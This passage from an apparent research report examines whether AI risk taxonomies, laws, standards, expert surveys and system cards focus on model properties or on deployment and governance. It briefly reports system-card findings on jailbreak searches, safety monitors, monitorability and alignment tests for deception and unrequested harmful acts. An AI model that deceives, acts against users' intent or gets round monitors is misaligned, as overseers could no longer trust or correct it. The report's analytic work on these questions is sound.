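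Deployment and organisational factors are even harder to find. None of the 24 subdomains is devoted to excessive permissions, missing backups, or the staffing and incentives of a developer's safety team. A warning about the support agent's access to customer records would probably be classified under unsafe use or lack of robustness, so a reader who counted only the subdomain labels would miss that it was about permissions.

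### How far the count can be trusted

The team's selection rules affect the balance. They excluded documents that cover how organisations should assess risk or that discuss sources of risk, such as sociotechnical ones, only in general terms. They added this exclusion after registering their research plan, and it makes sense for a catalogue of specific risks, but it removes many of the documents most likely to discuss management and oversight. The team also left out frameworks for a single sector, such as healthcare, where authors know the setting and can say more about deployment.

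The team later discarded 87 entries that did not fit its definition of a risk, such as one that read "governance - regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. The discarded entries are too few to change the overall results, but a separate count of governance topics would need to include those about governance.

Frameworks also repeat one another's content. The 2025 collection counts three related taxonomies by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, as separate documents. The first two cover exactly the same 13 subdomains. None of the three covers governance failure or competitive dynamics, so counting them separately slightly lowers the share of documents that cover each topic. With only one of the three in the count, governance failure would appear in about 31 per cent of documents instead of 30.

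Borrowing between different groups of authors is harder to correct for. Twenty of the 65 documents were narrative reviews or surveys of existing literature, so many of their risks probably came from earlier publications. Ten documents that name the same risk may reflect ten separate judgements or one influential paper. The team's own domain taxonomy started from Weidinger's 2022 version. The coders added categories for AI system safety, security vulnerabilities, competition and governance because many entries on those subjects didn't fit the existing ones.

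Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that only one person extracted each risk and only one person coded it. Nobody has yet tested whether independent coders would agree, which matters when the gap between AI and humans is only four percentage points. The Repository also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so Slattery and colleagues decline to say whether 13 per cent is too little attention to risks before deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the Repository, has separately asked experts to rate the 24 risks and uses the same taxonomy to classify reported incidents.

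### Do the remedies lean the same way?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also keeps a database of mitigations (measures to reduce risk), grouped into governance, technical, operational, transparency and accountability controls. Most of these categories cover what organisations do, such as assigning responsibility, running procedures and publishing information. Technical controls can change the model, as safety training does, or its surroundings, as an output filter does. Overall, the categories therefore focus more on factors outside the model than the list of risks does. They are only a rough guide to how much attention those factors get, because one category may contain many more measures than another.

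A difference in this direction would be unsurprising. Descriptions of a risk usually start with what goes wrong, which with AI is often an output or an action, while a remedy has to be something a person can do. Slattery and colleagues similarly observe that many risks presented as AI risks require a human to act differently during design, development, governance or use. For instance, a framework may list wrong deletions as a failure of the AI system and a confirmation step as the remedy. Its list of risks would then focus more on the model and its list of remedies more on governance and deployment, though the two lists would be consistent.

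Listing many organisational remedies also does not show that they work. The Initiative's guidance tells users to separate mitigation measures from evidence about how well they work.

The Initiative's governance map, updated in April 2026, applies the Repository's risk categories to laws and other governance documents. It also classifies these documents by features such as jurisdiction, sector, legal status, stage of the AI life cycle and the actors involved. Researchers can use it to see which risks lawmakers address and which they leave out. However, a law can cover a risk without requiring anyone to examine a particular layer. A law about loss of control, for example, could require tests of the model, limits on its permissions or both, and researchers have to read the text of the duty to find out which.

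### The EU AI Act's two triggers

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, duties for most AI systems depend on how people will use them. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, explains that the Act sorts systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk according to what they do. High-risk uses include critical infrastructure, recruitment, education, law enforcement and essential services. Banned uses include inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so the same model could be lawful in a medical tool and unlawful in software that rates the mood of call-centre staff.

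The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before the system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial change later requires a new assessment, which would address the problem of a system that gains powers after its first evaluation. The rule probably wouldn't apply to the retailer's support agent, though, because ordinary online shopping is not a high-risk use.

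Deployers have separate duties once the high-risk rules apply to them. Article 26 of the Act requires them to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover how they will use the system, who could suffer harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. Almost all of these duties concern deployment and organisational factors, and a deployer can fulfil them without testing the underlying model.

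For general-purpose models, the Act starts from the model itself. Article 51 singles out models with "systemic risk", which have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the values the model learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about

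6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, which puts it just over the threshold. Nothing in the calculation depends on how people will use the model. A developer can work it out before training is complete, when nobody yet knows who the deployers will be.

Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk. Most of the criteria for designation in Annex XIII concern the model, including its size, training data, types of input and output, and results on capability tests. Others concern its reach, such as the number of registered users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach is external to the model, but it indicates how far a fault could spread, not how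 carefully those businesses use the model.

Fry objects more broadly to sorting AI by risk. Fry argues that nobody can calculate the probability or impact of bad outcomes for some AI technologies, so the word "risk" suggests more knowledge than regulators have. Fry also argues that choosing which risks matter requires judging whose interests count. Both objections apply to the Act's triggers. Computation and type of use are convenient triggers because regulators can establish them before an assessment begins, but neither measures expected harm.

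### From the model to its surroundings

The model trigger leads to duties that extend beyond the model itself. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to assess risks that may come from their development, release or use. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU Code of Practice divides the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group for affordances and other sources.

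Capabilities include carrying out cyberattacks and evading human oversight. Propensities include a tendency to invent facts, pursue goals against the user's intent or collude with other AI models. The third group covers much of the deployment layer: access to tools and physical systems, the level of human oversight, how the developer releases the model and the number of users. It also includes the balance between attackers and defenders, which is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse. Testing only capabilities would therefore leave out a large part of what the Code lists for providers to consider.

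The Code's list of risk sources does not include staffing, commercial incentives or competition. Separate commitments require the company to allocate responsibilities, provide adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The Code therefore treats the company much more as the manager of risk than as a possible source of it. An assessor could follow the list carefully without asking whether a release deadline had shortened the tests.

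California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, also sets a computation threshold. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU figure, so the model in the calculation above would not be covered. The main duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. Revenue is an organisational trigger that gives some indication of whether a company can pay for an assessment but does not measure how dangerous its model is.

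SB 53 requires these large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must also cover the model's security, the developer's internal governance and the risks of using the model inside the company. Developers must therefore address their own organisation, but the law largely lets them decide what good practice is. It does not require businesses that only use the model to assess anything.

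### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and has no computation threshold. It has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibilities and sets policies. Under Map, it establishes the system's purpose, its setting and the people affected. Under Measure, it tests and tracks the risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. The organisation would thus describe the setting before deciding what to measure. At the retailer, this would mean asking what the support agent is for and which records it can change before counting its errors.

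The framework lists 72 desired outcomes, with 19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage. Even if every outcome under Measure concerned the model, and some do not, the model would account for only 31 per cent of the list. This count has the same weakness as the Repository's. Writing a policy and running a month of tests may each satisfy one outcome, so an organisation could follow the whole framework and still spend most of its effort on the model.

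ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, focuses most on the organisation. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to control how it develops or uses AI. The company must assess its AI risks and the effects of its AI systems on individuals and society. It must also compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out. The controls cover areas such as resources, data, suppliers and responsible use. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard. Certification is evidence that the company has a working process for finding problems, but it provides little evidence of how often a particular model makes errors.

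The table shows what brings each set of duties into play and what the assessor then has to examine.

| Rule or standard | What triggers the duty | What the assessment must cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, providers of high-risk systems | Deployment: the intended use | The system, in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse |
| AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | Deployment: the use, and for the rights assessment also the kind of deployer | The setting, the people affected and human oversight |
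| AI Act, models with systemic risk, with the EU Code | Model: capabilities, which the Act presumes from computation; sometimes reach | Capabilities, propensities, tools, oversight, release and users |
| SB 53 | Model: computation. Organisation: revenue, for the main duties | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, internal use and the developer's governance |
| NIST framework | None, as it is voluntary | All layers, starting with purpose and setting |
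| ISO/IEC 42001 | None in the standard itself; a company adopts it by choice or because a customer asks | The organisation's processes and the effects of its AI systems |

Three of the four laws in the table require an assessment that covers more than the layer that triggered it. A law triggered by a model's properties may therefore still require assessors to examine governance and deployment, but the trigger determines whose governance and deployment they examine. Under the model-based rules, the assessor works for the developer and can only anticipate what deployers will do.

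The retailer example shows the gap this leaves. The AI company behind the support agent might consider database access in general when it follows the EU Code, but it would not know that this retailer had combined permission to edit addresses with permission to delete accounts. SB 53 concerns far larger disasters, and the AI Act's duties on deployers probably would not apply to the retailer. Data-protection law might require the retailer to secure and back up its records. Of the AI-specific texts in the table, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are the most likely to lead somebody to check the agent's permissions before the accident, but both are voluntary for the retailer.

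## What experts and practitioners say in surveys

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of the AI Risk Repository's 24 risks could cause by 2030 and who should address it. Few earlier surveys had compared AI risks with one another. The experts rated dangerous capabilities and governance failure on the same scale, so this survey comes closer than most to comparing risks from model properties with risks from governance and deployment.

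### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Anonymity makes participants less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements caused only by a misread definition. The first round was in September 2025 and the others were in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

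Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They named their own fields of expertise and rated the severity of risks only in those fields. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Governance failure had 155 raters, misalignment 125, dangerous capabilities 120 and competitive dynamics 68.

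For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The scale described each level for ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. A substantial outcome could mean 1 to 99 deaths, and a severe one up to a million. A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or more, or something comparable in another area, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An expert who put 10 points on minor, 40 on substantial, 35 on severe and 15 on catastrophic would have given a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and a mean severity of

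0.10 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.55

on a scale from 1 to 5.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their current practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### Model and governance risks side by side

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, plus governance failure and misalignment (which the Repository calls AI pursuing its own goals).

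| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | about 14% | – | 5–10% |
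| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The study's main table gives intervals only for the five most severe risks. The figure for misalignment is the sum of the 9 per cent that remained and the reported fall of eight points. For governance failure, Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14 to 17 per cent that also covers competitive dynamics, while PPC Land, a trade publication, reports 14 per cent. Some entries are given as 5–10% because every risk kept at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe under mitigations and only five stayed above 10 per cent.

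The experts gave dangerous capabilities, which come closest to a pure model risk, the highest chance of catastrophe. They rated competitive dynamics, a governance factor, as less likely to end in catastrophe but equally severe on average, with a mean of 3.49 for both. The intervals for the two risks overlap, and the figures for misalignment and governance failure both fall inside the interval for competitive dynamics, so the order of these risks is uncertain. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed or whether they were right.

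These results do not support an assessment that looks only at the model, or one that treats the model as minor. They also do not show how much of the total risk comes from the model and how much from governance and deployment, because experts could rate only the 24 risks they were given. Excessive permissions, for example, were not on the list, so no expert could rate them as severe. Saeri and colleagues reply that the Repository's taxonomy was the most comprehensive available and that a more detailed list would have overburdened participants, who already had to rate 24 risks in several ways.

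### One catastrophe under several headings

Suppose a developer shortens its tests to beat a rival, no regulator intervenes, and the released model helps a group build a biological weapon. An expert could count the resulting deaths under any of four categories: competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks. Even the dangerous capabilities category extends beyond the model, because its definition includes harm from malicious people and from capabilities that somebody provides to the system. The study's supplement describes the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, but according to a note in the main paper, help with a biological weapon could belong to two of them.

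The experts' written comments show that they handled the overlap differently. One gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, such as racing and unsafe deployment. Another saw little harm in a lack of transparency itself, since other categories already covered its consequences. Because the first expert counted downstream harms toward their cause and the second did not, an average of such answers cannot show how much each layer contributes.

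For the same reason, the percentages do not add up to a total. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' own warning against combining them. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the 18 were different descriptions of the same catastrophe, the chance would be 10 per cent. The survey included no question about how the risks are connected, so its results do not show where the experts' view lies between these extremes.

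### What counts as a catastrophe

The threshold combines very different events. If a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion were equally bad, each death would count as $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas of harm, and that some experts may have focused on money because it is easier to estimate. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. This left no level for losses between the two amounts, but they decided against adding one because it would have made the task harder without much gain in precision.

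Some comments suggest that the threshold was easier to reach than the word "catastrophe" implies. Comments on fraud, false information and cyberattacks put it at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. On that reading, fraud is already at the catastrophic level and would reach the five-year total if it continued at its present rate. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, even if society as a whole was better off.

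It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts attributed to AI. One expert asked whether the survey meant the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on a discussion forum, where Vasco Grilo wondered in a comment whether the estimates would change much if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If not, he suggested, AI might have become associated with existing dangers because people built it into everything.

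Saeri and colleagues compare the results with risk standards such as those for dams, under which a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but they note that the percentages summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The survey's threshold also includes losses that might build up gradually across the world, unlike a standard for dams.

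### What the mitigations could change

Mean severity fell for every risk under pragmatic mitigations, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The five risks that stayed above 10 per cent were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that some risks may persist because of structural causes, such as competition and market concentration, and that guardrails on models alone may not be enough. It recommends competition policy and labour protections alongside technical measures.

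The figures support that explanation only in part. It fits power centralisation and inequality, which arise largely from markets. But competitive dynamics is as structural as any risk on the list, and the chance of catastrophe from it fell by almost three fifths, from 16.6 to 7 per cent, while the chance from dangerous capabilities fell by a little over two fifths, from 21.5 to 12 per cent. If structural risks were always the hardest to reduce, the chance from dangerous capabilities would have fallen by the larger proportion.

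The wording of the scenario may partly explain the larger falls. It assumes that organisations and governments make sensible efforts to reduce risk, which rules out much of what people mean by a reckless race or a failure of governance. Saeri and colleagues offer three other explanations: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or risks that start higher may have more room to fall. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

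The scenario names no measures, so one expert may have imagined better tests of models, another an international treaty, and a third both. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because a specific budget or policy might have anchored the answers, but they accept that the vagueness makes the two scenarios harder to compare. The six experts in the trial understood the description as realistic action in the near term. One participant noticed that their estimate had moved by about five points and wondered how much of the shift came from preferring round numbers.

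The survey also did not cover which measures work, what they cost or how easily each risk could be reduced. Saeri and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and propose a separate Delphi study of mitigations. Without that study, the finding that dangerous capabilities pose a high risk is not evidence that changing the model is the best way to reduce it. Tighter control over access to the model or a law might reduce it more, and the ratings don't show which option would work best.

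### Who took part

The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general, because people who are worried about AI may be more willing to spend three rounds answering questions about its dangers. They may also be most worried about the field they chose to study. Saeri and colleagues could track the response to two of their four recruitment channels. They invited 826 people through those two, and 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks.

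Nearly four fifths of the participants came from North America or Europe. Of all participants, 102 worked at universities and only nine at companies developing the most advanced AI. Few therefore had inside knowledge of how such companies decide what to test and when to release their systems, which is knowledge that matters for judging organisational factors.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. They still preferred specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that general forecasters lack. The choice is reasonable for comparing risks, but it makes the absolute percentages less reliable.

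The risks are also hard to compare because different groups rated them. One question avoided this problem because the whole panel answered it, choosing up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation, disinformation, loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics was not among the top five, although the 68 people who rated it gave it the joint highest severity. Those 68 may understand competition better than the others, or they may overestimate the importance of their subject. The two questions also differed, since a person can consider a risk severe without choosing it as one of their top three concerns.

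### Whom the experts hold responsible

The experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study calls governance actors, scored 4 or 5 for most. People affected by AI without necessarily using it scored 2 or 3, and users at most 3. Deployers were rated moderately to highly responsible for many risks.

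The ratings for vulnerability were almost the reverse. Users and affected people scored 4 or 5 across nearly all the risks, and developers typically 3 or 4. Saeri and colleagues note that this is normal in other industries. Passengers suffer most in a plane crash, for example, but engineers and regulators have the main duty to prevent it. They argue that AI lacks the mandatory standards and liability rules that give the responsible parties a reason to act.

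They think the high rating for developers fits the reach of a single model, which can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. A safeguard in the model or the system around it can therefore reduce several risks at once, while action by deployers or users may come too late or be too small in scale. They do not think developers will do enough voluntarily, because a company that slows down for safety bears the disadvantages alone while everyone shares the benefit. Competition may also lead developers to lobby for weaker rules, so both groups with the main responsibility could fail at the same time.

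The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and experts rated it with a single number. A developer could receive a 5 because its decisions cause harm, because it has the skills to prevent that harm, or because people think it ought to take the lead. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference. The high ratings therefore can't show that experts think most harm originates with developers.

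Several written comments give deployers a larger role than the averages suggest. On security, one expert argued that the vulnerability lies in the AI system, not the model, and that holding the model's developer responsible was wrong because no system can be expected to secure itself. On privacy, an expert with experience at a deployer said that deployers choose the supplier and control what the system logs, how long it keeps the data, and who has access. The same reasoning would make the online retailer responsible for its support agent's permission to delete accounts.

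On reliability, one expert held deployers mainly responsible for matching a system to its use, but raised the responsibility rating for developers after reading other comments. The expert reasoned that deployers can make a good match only if developers tell them clearly what the model can and cannot do, and thought that developers fail to do this.

The high rating for governance actors also drew criticism. One participant thought it was a category error, comparing regulators to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes they try, and saw a regulator's task as making others address the risk. Other experts scored governments as high as any developer because only governments can set binding rules. These experts could agree on what regulators should do and still give different scores.

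Saeri and colleagues regard such disagreements as largely normative, so more data would not settle them. They counted a rating as a consensus when at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and a majority chose the median. They put that majority at 60 per cent in one place in the paper and 50 per cent in another. Agreement was most common at the ends of the scale, so the results show who has primary responsibility more clearly than how much responsibility belongs to those rated in the middle.

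### Surveys that ask about AI as a whole

Many earlier surveys asked for one estimate of the danger from AI. Saeri and colleagues cite two prominent examples: *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of researchers by AI Impacts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They quote the tournament's estimate of a roughly 3 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century.

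A single estimate of this kind avoids counting the same catastrophe several times, but nobody can divide it between the model and its surroundings afterwards. Suppose one respondent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that developers will build a model capable of causing extinction and a 10 per cent chance that every safeguard around it will fail. Another thinks the chances are 10 and 30 per cent. Both would answer

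0.3 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%

although the first is more worried about models and the second about safeguards.

The tournament's estimates for 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, were far lower than the Delphi study's. Most of the gap may come from the definitions, since the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths and the Delphi study's was one million, with financial loss as an alternative. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is a loose test because an estimate of 10 per cent would pass it against a forecast of 1 per cent. The forecasting question they cite also uses a different threshold, of 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion.

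### What downstream developers report

Most of the Delphi panel studied AI risk or worked on policy. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) instead questioned people who build software on top of models that others have trained. These downstream developers determine many deployment factors because they choose the model, adapt it, test it in the product and decide how to monitor it. The study covered general software and left out safety-critical fields such as aviation, where strict engineering rules already apply.

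Gao and colleagues first interviewed 16 practitioners for about an hour each and sorted their answers into themes. They then asked 86 practitioners in a survey how important they considered different failures, how often they took various precautions and which obstacles they recognised. Finally, they compared the developers' concerns with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI.

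The concerns were about data, the model's behaviour, and misuse or exploitation by attackers. Developers were generally well aware of these problems, but their precautions varied widely and followed no consistent system. Precautions were weakest during preparation and model selection, before most of the product exists. At the retailer, this is when engineers would either compare several models' records on ambiguous instructions or choose one without checking.

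Developers mostly attributed these weaknesses to the organisations and rules around them. The main obstacle, which affected every stage of development, was a lack of guidance from policies and regulations. Developers also lacked standard benchmarks and good methods for monitoring a product after release. Documentation was poor too, so an engineer may have to choose from the many models on a site such as Hugging Face without basic information about how each was made. Gao and colleagues recommend that model developers improve their documentation, and that researchers and policymakers write a practical checklist with instructions for each precaution.

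The developers' concerns were mostly about data, models and attackers, while the obstacles they described were mostly organisational and regulatory. This resembles the difference between the Repository's lists of risks and remedies, but it partly reflects the study's design. Gao and colleagues defined a failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by the AI component that causes immediate technical harm. A manager's decision to skip a review would not meet this definition, though it could appear among the obstacles. The answers are therefore good evidence of what hinders developers but weaker evidence of what causes harm.

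Comparing the developers' opinions with incidents revealed gaps in both awareness and practice. The comparison is an imperfect check on those opinions because incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported. A failure that worries developers may also rarely appear in the reports because their precautions against it work, so a lack of matching incidents would not show that the concern was misplaced. Even if there were many matching incidents, they would not show whether the model or its deployment was at fault.

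A survey of 86 practitioners is also too small to describe software companies in general, and people may describe their precautions more favourably than an outside observer would. MIT Sloan reports that the Delphi team plans to examine the public documents of influential AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses to AI risks are proportionate to the experts' concerns. Documents can cover many more companies than interviews, but they record official policy, which may differ from what teams do. Gao and colleagues' interviews suggest that two teams with the same awareness of a risk may still take very different precautions.

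## What tests of models and of models in use find

Testers can change one factor, keep the others fixed and measure the difference, whereas surveys collect opinions about how much the model and its surroundings matter. Developers run many such tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, covers the whole process from the first concern to the decision to release.

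### From threat model to release decision

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm with the model and how. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could do all the engineering without human involvement. OpenAI assumes that one of a novice's main difficulties is laboratory skill, especially skill learned only by practice. Its capability tests for the High level therefore consist of questions about laboratory work, mostly about why an experiment went wrong.

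OpenAI bases the thresholds on how human experts performed. For three of the four tests, the threshold is roughly the score that 80 per cent of experts fell below. For the test of tacit knowledge (things people know from experience but rarely write down), it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

| Test for the High level | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
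|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some of these questions and a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance. On tacit knowledge, the adjustment raises the score from 38 correct answers to 54, so whether Astra crosses the threshold depends entirely on how the 16 refusals are scored. A propensity can hide a capability in this way. OpenAI counted three of the four thresholds as crossed and treated Astra as High, as a precaution.

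The tests for the Critical level involve more guesswork. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a harmless human protein would affect the protein's function, and scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI set the threshold for this test at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting it was difficult. OpenAI uses the task as a stand-in for skills that might help somebody design a pathogen, so the result is reassuring only if both the task and the threshold are well chosen.

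The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a written description rather than a test score. One way to meet it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, or "hardened", critical systems without human help. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without guidance. After 29 hours, it had an attack that worked on a version lacking some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours, the attack worked on the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, though a stricter reading of "hardened" or "many" could have supported the opposite conclusion.

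The next step is to test the safeguards. Besides training the model to refuse, OpenAI uses monitors that block dangerous answers, restricts suspicious accounts and reserves some capabilities for vetted users. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches, which could use the model's private reasoning, found new ones, and OpenAI added protections against them.

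OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient for release. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company first limited the release to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Because the model had reached the highest capability level, OpenAI strengthened the protections around it, and the decision to release it depended on whether those protections were good enough.

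Developers do not always repeat every step when they assess a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. The comparison saves work, but an error in the first assessment would carry over to the second. In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

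### One system card by layer

The Astra card can also show how a developer divides its attention. The table covers the card's main sections, but not the opening summary or the appendices on later products. It splits the section on severe risks into capabilities and safeguards because these concern different layers. Under the counting rule from the start of this report, each part belongs to the layer that most of its content examines, whatever its title.

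| Part of the card | What it examines | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training | How OpenAI trained the model | Model |
| Internal deployment | Isolation, access and monitoring inside OpenAI | Deployment and organisation |
| Model safety | Responses to harmful and harmless requests | Model |
| Robustness | Resistance to jailbreaks and planted instructions | Model |
| Health | Quality and safety of health answers | Model |
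| Hallucinations | Factual errors | Model |
| Alignment | Deception and harmful acts that nobody requested | Model |
| Monitorability | How well monitors can detect misbehaviour | Model and deployment |
| Capabilities | Skill in biology, hacking and AI research | Model |
| Safeguards | Monitors, account restrictions, vetted access, security | Mostly deployment |

Seven of the card's ten parts mainly concern the model, two mainly concern its surroundings and one concerns both. None is devoted to staffing, release deadlines or pressure from competitors. But this count doesn't measure how much work went into each part. For example, the card has only a few paragraphs on OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks, which tested the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI estimates that one portion of this search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 chip.

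The card has ten parts, but none is devoted to bias, energy use or working conditions. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed a framework for spotting such gaps, with three layers of evaluation: what a system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects society. Most of the Astra card belongs to the first layer. Its mental-health tests come close to the second, but they use simulated users, so they measure whether the model's replies follow OpenAI's policy, not how a conversation affects a person.

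*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) maps evaluations by developers and third parties together, because a single card cannot show whether anyone else has evaluated what it omits. The two groups cannot always evaluate the same things. An academic can test a released model for bias, for example, but may have to rely on the developer for figures on the energy used in training.

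### The same model in different conditions

A test result depends on both the model and everything the testers connect to it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness, which the Foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text available to it as it works). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99 per cent.

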